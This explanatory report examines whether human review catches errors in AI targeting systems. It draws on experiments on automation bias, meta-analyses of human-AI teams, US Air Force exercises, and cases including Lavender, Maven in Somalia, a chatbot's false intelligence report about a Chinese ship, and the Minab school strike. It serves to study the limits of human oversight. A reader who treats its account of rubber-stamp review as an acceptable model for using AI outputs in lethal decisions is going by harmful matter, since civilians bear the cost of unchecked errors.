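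Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in experience. They scored everyone on knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI, and estimated how often people with each score would switch after advice from an algorithm. The estimate is 20 percent for people with the lowest scores, peaks at 25 percent for those with modest scores, and falls to 16 percent for those with the highest. They read this as distrust among people who know nothing about AI, over-reliance among those who know a little, and something closer to good judgment among those who know a lot.

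The curve counts switches, not mistakes, so someone who switches often may be accepting good corrections. A better measure in the same study counts only switches from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of those switches improved the answer for people with little background in AI, and nearly 70 percent did for people with a lot. This is evidence that knowing how such systems work helps, but few people were at the well-informed end of the scale. Three-quarters of the sample scored below about a third of the maximum, and only 25 of some 9,000 people got both knowledge questions right.

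Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching towards it by less than two percentage points. If officers behave similarly, telling them that a model is still in trials would do little to make them more careful. The description mattered more to people who had got every practice round right, who switched about 20 percent of the time when the algorithm was described as extensively tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time under either description.

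Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* summarises an experiment in which Sophie Nightingale and colleagues showed people real and synthetic faces, along with guidance presented as coming from AI or from humans. People with a positive view of AI were more likely to be misled by its guidance. The officers most eager to adopt a targeting system could therefore be a poor choice as its only reviewers, and they may also end up running the cell that uses it.

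### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. An analyst assessing the suspected rocket store at the farm might see hay trailers in a photograph and still accept the software's result, or she might never open the photograph. The two experiments on enemies and aircraft cover only the first kind of failure, because participants had no further evidence to look for. Staff in a headquarters nearly always have another picture they could check, so failing to look may be the more common failure there.

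Time pressure and stress make automation bias worse, according to Bode, who cites 2010 work by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Her brief includes no experiment, but the claim fits the aircraft survey, in which people switched more often when the picture was harder to read or they had less time.

Vigilance also falls when errors are rare, a problem that Bode calls long-documented. Part of the decline is a reasonable response to experience rather than boredom. In an invented example, a reviewer has learned to notice a warning sign, such as a vehicle with an odd shadow, that appears in 60 percent of wrong nominations and 5 percent of right ones. If 100 nominations in 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer sees the sign 105 times, and in 60 of those cases (57 percent) the nomination is wrong. Engineers then improve the model until only 10 in 1,000 are wrong. The reviewer now sees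 the sign about 55 times, and only 6 of those nominations are wrong. A reviewer who sends nominations back because of that sign will be mistaken nearly nine times out of ten, and the targeting staff will tell them so. Most people in that position would start to wait for a stronger sign before objecting.

The better model is still an improvement if the number of nominations stays the same. Even if the reviewer stops catching anything, 10 wrong nominations get through instead of 70. The gain disappears if the force nominates seven times as many targets because of the model's good record.

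People also lose interest in checking work that they used to do themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to find a language model's marking errors in 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the kinds of answer that the model marked badly. The workshops were small and meant to help design better screens, so they did not measure what share of errors people caught. But they are relevant to staff who must approve long lists, since a person can check every item while finding the job pointless and doing it badly.

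Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has seen. Holbrook's participants and those in the aircraft survey gave their own answers before they saw any advice, so they were anchored to their own judgment, and many still abandoned it. Target reviewers usually see the software's answer first. The yellow box and the score of 0.93 are on the screen before the analyst has formed a view, and she then has to find reasons to reject them. In medicine and other fields, researchers have found that wrong suggestions from software lead people into mistakes they would have avoided alone. Answering first probably gave the participants some protection that reviewers lack. A headquarters could adopt the same order, though reviews would take somewhat longer.

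### When a person improves on the machine

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on its task, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The paper reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

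People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). When people chose between fixed options, as an approving officer does, the loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27). When they produced something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain (g = 0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study that used the same screens and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each task. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. On photographs of birds,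 they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore advice about it.

In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, analysts were much better than Maven at identifying objects, so human review should help a good deal. But detectors have improved since then, and the better they get, the less human review is likely to help. The evidence doesn't cover systems that score people, because the 2024 analysis of people working with AI included only tasks that each could do alone, and no analyst can rank a whole population by its phone records.

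*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about people who oversee AI systems, questions whether the overall loss still exists, since it disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023. The most recent evidence suggests that the loss returned or never disappeared. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, this time only on generative AI, the family of models that includes chatbots. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

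The newer analysis has weaknesses that the older one lacks. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Of the 1,955 results, 171 included a measurement of the AI alone, so the finding of a loss rests on less than a tenth of the material. Both analyses also pool outcomes as different as speed, accuracy and writing quality, and results vary enormously between experiments, so the average of −0.35 does not predict how a targeting cell would perform. The agreement between two nearly separate bodies of research is stronger evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a person plus a machine is automatically better than either alone.

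A loss in these analyses is also not an argument for removing the person. The analyses generally count a missed launcher and a bombed lorry as equal errors, as the calculation of 885 against 900 correct decisions did. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between people with the software and people without it. People with the software perform better in that comparison, but it measures overall performance and doesn't show how many of the machine's errors people caught.

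The evidence is not encouraging for a common defense of human review, which is that a person will notice when a machine faces conditions it wasn't trained for. An example is a detector trained on deserts and used in snow. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested three difficult tasks on examples unlike the AI's training data. People working with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

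### Explanations and trust

Designers often hope that explaining the software's output will help reviewers catch more errors. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to results. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because explanations can make a person more accurate without making them better at spotting the model's errors. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 70 percent of the time and a model is right 90 percent of the time. If the reviewer follows the model on half the cases, picked roughly at random, and decides the rest alone, they will be right 80 percent of the time. If persuasive explanations then lead the reviewer to follow the model every time, their accuracy rises to 90 percent, but they catch none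 of its errors.

Nobody has shown that this happened in the studies behind the 2026 figure. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. But any force that tests explanations should measure separately how often reviewers reject wrong nominations and how often they reject right ones. An explanation such as "launchers seen here on three dates" is useful if it leads the analyst to open the pictures for those dates and the dates between, but if she only reads it, it gives her one more reason to agree with the nomination.

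Language models make mistakes harder to catch because they can write a fluent reason for almost any recommendation. In the 2026 analysis, the AI far outperformed people on decisions but did about as well as they did on creative tasks. People therefore have less skill of their own to draw on when judging a persuasive argument for a decision.

### The Air Force exercises

The studies so far mostly used students, online volunteers and professionals from civilian fields. The US Air Force has tried its software with serving personnel in a series of two-week exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, where military staff, companies and air force programmers built tools for running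 a fast-moving air battle. Two more followed that year.

The published results are about speed and quantity. Elizabeth Frost, an air force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air force advances AI tools*) that average decision time fell sevenfold in the first exercise and that, in the second, machines generated 30 times as many recommendations as people working alone. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, reported that two companies in the second exercise each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that these were as accurate as people's. Only 70 percent of one algorithm's recommendations were valid, but the department said a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

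In the third exercise, seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on courses of action, the air force's term for plans to carry out a mission. A bomber might have several ways to reach its target, for example, each with its own dangers and its own need for tankers, jamming and reconnaissance. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by DVIDS, the military's own media service, reports that the software drew up plans in under a minute and that the best software reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the standard.

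These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, and they come from the office that runs the programme. Its director, Colonel John Ohlund, told Breaking Defense that the comparison had many caveats. His team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or grossly false output, in that exercise. Breaking Defense contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that an official's account of the second exercise was more measured than the enthusiastic press release. As with any review, a count of errors would also leave out subtle ones that nobody noticed.

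The exercises had people and machines write plans but did not test whether people would catch a machine's bad plan. A plan can also have a valid route to an unlawful target. At 6,000 solutions an hour, one person would have 0.6 seconds to read each. If 70 percent are valid, 1,800 an hour are not, and even at 97 percent, 180 are not. Staff would look at only the few that the software ranked highest, so the safety of the process would depend mostly on whether the ranking pushed bad plans to the bottom.

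Frost calls the tools "not perfect" but expects that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". The research that Vaccaro and colleagues collected shows the opposite on average. Frost's forecast is more plausible for drafting plans than for approving targets, because drafting is closer to the creative tasks on which their 2024 analysis found a small, uncertain gain. The 48 percent figure is still a reason for doubt, because battle managers who write a sound plan only about half the time when working against the clock may also have trouble recognising an unsound one.

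The air force held a larger follow-up, called MASH, in May 2026. Ohlund said that analysis was still under way, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions and more viable options (Host 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

### From volunteers to targeting officers

Experiments can show how a machine's advice affects people's decisions because researchers control the quality of the advice. Holbrook and colleagues knew that the robot's advice was worthless, and the aircraft survey assigned good and bad advice at random, so the change in people's answers must have come from the advice. In a war, an investigator who finds that an officer approved a wrong target can rarely tell whether the officer would have made the same mistake without the software.

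Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the personnel who identify aircraft, because those personnel are relatively junior and there is no reason to think they would respond differently. This is reasonable as a claim about attitudes to AI, since few officers have decades of experience with it, but weak as a claim about skill. In the practice rounds the average participant got 2.65 out of 5 right, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Horowitz and Kahn's results also show that the people who were best at the task switched their answers less often and paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. Together with the bird photographs, this suggests that a trained imagery analyst would catch more errors than the volunteers did.

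Analysts can also consult fresh imagery and colleagues, which no participant could do. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) benefited less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason not to treat online samples as typical.

Other differences make an officer's position harder than a volunteer's. Half of the advice in the aircraft survey was wrong, but an officer may review dozens of correct nominations before meeting a wrong one. The volunteers worked for one short session, while officers in the first week of a war may be short of sleep and have a general waiting for their answers. An officer may also have watched the system succeed for months, which gives better grounds for trusting it than Holbrook's participants had and makes a wrong nomination harder to reject.

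In real operations, trained crews have both missed and caught machine errors. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. They attribute them partly to failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to the crews' organisation, whose established practice was to rely on the automatic settings. Patriot crews had more training on their system than most officers will have on a model that changes every 90 days. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, by contrast, noticed that an algorithm was getting worse and switched it off. However, they saw the decline over many detections, which is easier than noticing that one particular nomination is wrong.

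This evidence does not establish how often a real targeting cell catches errors. The 30 percent in the invented example could be 10 percent for an exhausted staff reviewing phone records and 80 percent for rested analysts looking at clear pictures of vehicles. If 1,000 of 10,000 nominations were wrong, the first staff would approve 900 wrong targets and the second 200. A commander cannot know how many errors their own staff misses without measuring its catch rate.

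## What did human approval amount to in Gaza, Syria and Somalia?

No armed force appears to have published the share of wrong nominations its targeting staff catch. The public evidence consists of testimony from people who approved targets, journalists' books and leaks, and outside monitors' counts of the dead. It can show what the software proposed and who gave permission, but seldom how many wrong nominations people rejected.

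### The Gospel

Israel's air force ran out of targets in Gaza during the 2014 war and again in 2021. In 2019 the military set up a target administration division in its intelligence directorate to find more, and staffed it with hundreds of officers and soldiers. The division uses the Gospel, and an analyst decides whether to forward each target the system proposes.

Aviv Kohavi, who led the military until January 2023, said that the division produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, up from 50 a year, and that the air force attacked half of them. According to another account, the Gospel produced about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. These figures are hard to reconcile, since half of 100 targets a day over 11 days is about 550. Kohavi may have counted everything the division produced, or described its best days.

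A lecturer interviewed by NPR estimated that 20 intelligence officers would once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel produced 200 in 10 to 12 days. The old method therefore took 60 to 120 officer-days per target. If the same 20 officers had handled the Gospel's output, they would have had about one officer-day to review each one. Much of the time under the old method must have been spent searching for targets, and a day is long enough to study pictures of a building and ask for a second source. On these numbers, the Gospel did not by itself make a serious check impossible.

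An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system had data on what was a target but none on what was not. The military had thrown away intelligence that analysts examined and decided did not point to a target. Such rejections are especially useful because they are the only record of the machine or an earlier analyst being wrong. Without them, the software could propose a building that a person had already ruled out. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

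By mid-December 2023 the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, at up to 250 a day. It is not known how many of these came from the Gospel. The Guardian reported that target files for private homes included an estimate of how many civilians the strike would probably kill. A senior military source described an algorithm that rated buildings green, yellow or red according to how far civilians had left them. In some cases, therefore, officers approved strikes with the expected number of civilian deaths in front of them, and a better check on the software's accuracy would not have changed their decision.

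### Lavender

The best-known account of Lavender, the system that scores people, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, in 2024. The Guardian published the same testimony, so its report is not independent confirmation. The officers said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

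Early in the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names from the list by hand and found that about 90 percent were correct. The military then approved the system for sweeping use. After that, an officer looked at each name before a strike. One told reporters that he spent about 20 seconds on each and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." According to +972 Magazine, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

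The sample was a real but limited test. If it contained 300 names, the true error rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people wrongly marked on a list of 37,000. The sample also tested the list at only one threshold, so an officer who later lowered the threshold could not rely on the 90 percent figure. And it measured whether a man belonged to one of the groups, which is a looser test than whether he fought for it.

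The second check could catch one kind of mistake. The groups' armed wings did not include women, so a woman's voice on a suspect's phone meant the phone had changed hands. If it had passed to a brother or a male neighbour, the officer would hear a man and approve. The officer would also approve a male civil defence worker whose calls resembled a fighter's. Because the list consisted of men, the check would have caught very few of the wrong names on it.

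The shortage of time was partly a choice. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour each, it would take 18,500 hours, or about a month for 50 analysts working 12-hour shifts. An army with hundreds of people in its target division could probably have found 50, although some strikes would have come later. One of the six officers said that a junior militant in wartime did not justify the manpower, and that "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence."

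Two sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli military usually attacked low-ranking men with unguided bombs, because precise ones were too scarce to use on them. A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked suspects until they went home, where they were easier to hit, so a wrong name could mean bombing a house with no militant in it. According to the magazine's sources, officers in the early weeks could accept the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior operative. By the time a name reached the officer who had 20 seconds to review it, other people had already decided whether the list was good enough, where to strike, and how many civilian deaths to accept.

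The military called some of these claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and the law. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as just a database and said analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definition of a target and complies with the military's further restrictions.

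The directive and the testimony can both be true, because some analysts may not have done what the directive required. The six officers are few and anonymous, and none of them saw the whole operation. But they described conduct that reflected badly on themselves, and their details are consistent. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 had described such a system at a public conference in 2023. The military has not released logs of how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected. Those logs would show which account is closer to ordinary practice.

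Internal military documents that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe a different program, Server in the Sky, which runs on computers aboard Hermes 450 and 900 drones. It detects and classifies targets and determines whether to send the information to command centres, the air force or ground troops. Documents are better evidence of what a system can do than recollections are, but these do not describe how officers reviewed the results. They do show another point at which software limits what a reviewer sees. An officer can reject what the drone sends but has no reason to ask about footage it did not send, even if it showed children entering the targeted house an hour earlier.

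The documents also describe equipment that could improve review. A set of ten cameras on one aircraft can cover up to 80 square kilometres, and analysts can reconstruct events from the recording. Someone unsure about a van could trace it back to where it set out. This takes minutes per van, so it would help only if commanders allowed the time.

### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published jointly with The Intercept, most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the people watching had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

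Helicopters fired on a vehicle carrying three men, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The survivor, Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He said the men were driving home from work at an olive press.

Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, in Manson's history of the project. The account of the victims comes from Barakat's interviews with NPR, and the US military rejected his claim. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but Shabibi reports that it never released the results. The military has not officially accepted that it harmed civilians that night, and the evidence behind its position is not available to compare with Barakat's.

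The detection was correct, as it was with the scrap tank in the 2020 test, but it did not establish whether the vehicle was a lawful target. The commander needed to know whether the people in it were coming to fight. He had soldiers on the ground in hostile territory at night, so he had reason to fear an unexpected vehicle nearby.

Nothing public shows how long he had to decide, what he saw besides the detection, or whether he knew that software had made it. He may have watched the vehicle's route on video and judged it threatening, or he may have treated its sudden appearance on the screen as the threat. Either way, a person decided to fire, but the software's detection prompted the decision. If nobody had noticed the vehicle, the men might have driven on, or the helicopter crews might have met it later at closer range, with even less time to judge.

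### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether a system makes such deaths more common. The analysis of Somalia is the first public attempt to count them. According to Manson's reporting, Maven reached Baledogle, a Somali air base where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars already had a record of alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, drawn from official statements, local and international news, photographs, videos and internal military documents (The Intercept, 2020). Shabibi compared the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

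| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike.

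The higher toll per strike might suggest worse targeting, but it rests on small numbers. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate had not changed, a gap this wide would still appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but it has an obvious rival explanation.

In 2017 the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, a column for Semafor, says the new rules lowered the threshold for drone strikes, moved approval from the White House to lower-ranking commanders, and required less certainty that civilians would be safe. Donald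 Bolduc, a retired general who had led American special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing a target had changed.

These changes could produce the whole pattern without any software. Lower-ranking officers with a weaker standard to meet would approve more strikes, and a larger share of those strikes would hit civilians. Maven could also have contributed, since its purpose is to find more targets faster. The two effects may have depended on each other, because finding more suspicious vehicles leads to more strikes only if officers may act on weak suspicion.

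The effects of the rule change and Maven are harder to separate because the rules changed in March 2017, so they already applied during the last nine months of the "before" period. Splitting Airwars' records at both March and December 2017 would help. A jump in the spring would suggest that the rules had an effect, and a second jump after December would be a reason to examine Maven more closely.

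Counts over longer periods suggest that politics affects the number of strikes more than software does. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* gives figures from New America, a Washington think tank, for each presidency: 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Donald Trump's first four, 51 in Joe Biden's four, and at least 190 so far in Trump's second term. Maven grew throughout Biden's presidency, yet strikes in Somalia were down by three-quarters from Trump's first term. Whether American forces there kept using Maven is not public, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect from the software, but the number of strikes evidently rose and fell with the orders.

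Accuracy is equally unclear. The first Maven models did badly in unfamiliar terrain, and Manson reports that their accuracy was at times less than 10 percent. Somalia should have been easier for them, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. That may be true of the risk to the programme's reputation, but a Somali family near a misidentified car faced the same danger as a family anywhere else.

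The casualty counts are also inexact. They are minimums, and reporters cannot reach much of Somalia. They can also be too high, because several foreign forces operate there. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria for including a strike risk attributing another country's attacks to the United States. Such errors would distort the comparison only if they became more or less common after 2017.

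The official count of civilian deaths in Somalia is probably much too low. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167 civilian deaths since 2007, of which the United States has confirmed five. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. At the time, Africa Command, the American headquarters for the region, said that its air strikes had killed no civilians.

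On 1 April 2018 an American strike near the town of El Buur killed a woman and a child. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that Africa Command denied civilian deaths for a year before admitting them. A Pentagon inquiry, described by the Pulitzer Center (2023), acknowledged both deaths but found that the personnel had followed standard procedures. The strike came four months after the Maven software arrived, but no source connects the two.

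These denials affect review as well as accountability. Officers judge how far to trust a system partly by its record, and engineers need to know about a model's mistakes to correct it. If the official record contains five civilian deaths in 18 years, nearly every past approval will look sound. Even the approvals that led to deaths at El Buur looked sound until after a year of outside pressure.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair answer to Palantir, which should support its own claim, but it doesn't show that Maven failed to reduce harm, because the loosened rules that might explain the rise in civilian deaths could also hide an improvement.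 Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept itself considers the role of AI almost impossible to establish while the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used it.

### The Chinese ship

The only case in which people are known to have caught the mistake in time involved a language model. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported this on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, and other outlets repeated its report.

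An analyst in special operations had asked a chatbot about information on the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with open sources and secret intercepted signals and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report and circulated it. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that the format mattered because decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

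Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and the chatbot had misidentified the material, and called off the operation.

CNN's sources did not identify these officials or explain what made them look again. The officials presumably went back to the manifest or questioned the analyst, because a well-formatted report would not have exposed the error. The analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer, and the commanders had accepted the analyst's report without having to know that a machine had drawn the conclusion, so they had no particular reason to doubt it. A line at the top of the report stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted a closer look before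 anyone launched an aircraft.

The circumstances also favoured a second look. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, so it would not have escaped if officers had waited a few hours, and they did not have a thousand such decisions to make that day. Boarding a Chinese vessel by mistake could have drawn the United States into a conflict with China, so senior people had a strong reason to be sure. An officer with a list of suspected junior militants has none of these advantages.

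The outcome does not prove that the safeguards work. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that comparable errors had happened before, according to CNN's sources, and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them in targeting. Someone seems to have caught this error only because they decided to reread a document at the last moment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying, so readers must take an unnamed source's word that the intelligence report was "entirely false".

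### Orders, time and secrecy

A person approved, or was about to approve, the use of force in all of these cases. In Gaza and Somalia, leaders relaxed the rules for approval around the time the software increased the supply of targets. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have been doing what his superiors wanted. Training him to resist automation bias would have achieved little unless they also gave him more time and a reason to refuse.

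Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. Reporters hear about disasters and near-disasters, but not about the analyst who rejects a bad nomination. Failures that nobody investigated are also missing, and Barisha would still be among them if Manson had not written her book. The records that could correct for this exist in some form, but they are secret or unpublished.

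| Case | Who approved | What is public about the check | What would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Intelligence officers | Testimony of about 20 seconds a name, which the military's account of independent checks contradicts | Logs of time spent and names rejected |
| Barisha | The ground commander | Nothing beyond the fact that he called in the attack | The Pentagon's second review, and what the commander saw |
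| Somalia | Commanders, at lower levels after 2017 | The general rules, but not the review of each strike | A dated list of the strikes that used Maven |
| Chinese ship | Commanders preparing the boarding | Officials reread the report shortly before the operation | Why they reread it, and how earlier errors came to light |

Armed forces have reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew which objects a detector misses would hide among them. Listing past strikes that used Maven would reveal much less, and the United States has come close to doing so once. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify the targets of that month's strikes in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about individual strikes. Local reports said up to three civilians were killed, and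 the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student.

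## Why did no one stop the strike on the Minab school?

Journalists have established far more about the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, than about Barisha or any single strike in Somalia. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds. A provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m. (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and was less than 100 yards from the base.

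Sources disagree about how many people died. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July) gives the count from Iranian state media. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* (Straight Arrow News) gives Amnesty International's figures, and *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives those of a United Nations fact-finding mission. Bloomberg used different estimates in June and September.

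| Source | Killed in all | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | – |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The figure of 168 children is uncertain. In March, Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gave 168 as the minimum number of dead of all ages, citing UN and Iranian officials, so later reports may have mistaken the total for a count of children. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded the names and ages of the dead, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, and such a list is the best way to settle the number.

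### An unpublished investigation

Most of the public detail about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published in September as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and said there were limits on what they could share. More than two dozen other unnamed people described targeting procedures or gave background.

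The officials blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions and said no single one was catastrophic. They may well be right, but that explanation leaves no particular officer at fault, and outsiders cannot compare it with the inquiry's report. Bloomberg's earlier article, published in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), and CNN's July reports agree with this account on the main facts, but their sources are also anonymous, and some may be the same people.

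Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command (Centcom), ordered the inquiry and appointed an air force general from outside the command to run it. The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom has kept it since. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, according to EconoTimes. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), a 17 November assessment by the law professors Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum, was based on "the available evidence".

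The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had carried it out, and in July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. Cooper came closer to acknowledging responsibility when he testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Hindustan Times reported that the UN mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

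### A label that was once correct

The Pentagon's official target intelligence database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. It listed the Minab site as an IRGC facility. That was accurate in 2013, when satellite images showed the school building and the base inside one compound. Amnesty concluded from imagery that a wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and a social media presence, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

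The people best placed to correct the label were analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database. They could have done so by comparing pictures of the site from 2013 and 2018, or by searching the internet for schools near the base, and none of this information was secret. The difficulty was the number of sites they had to check. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets there. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to replace it.

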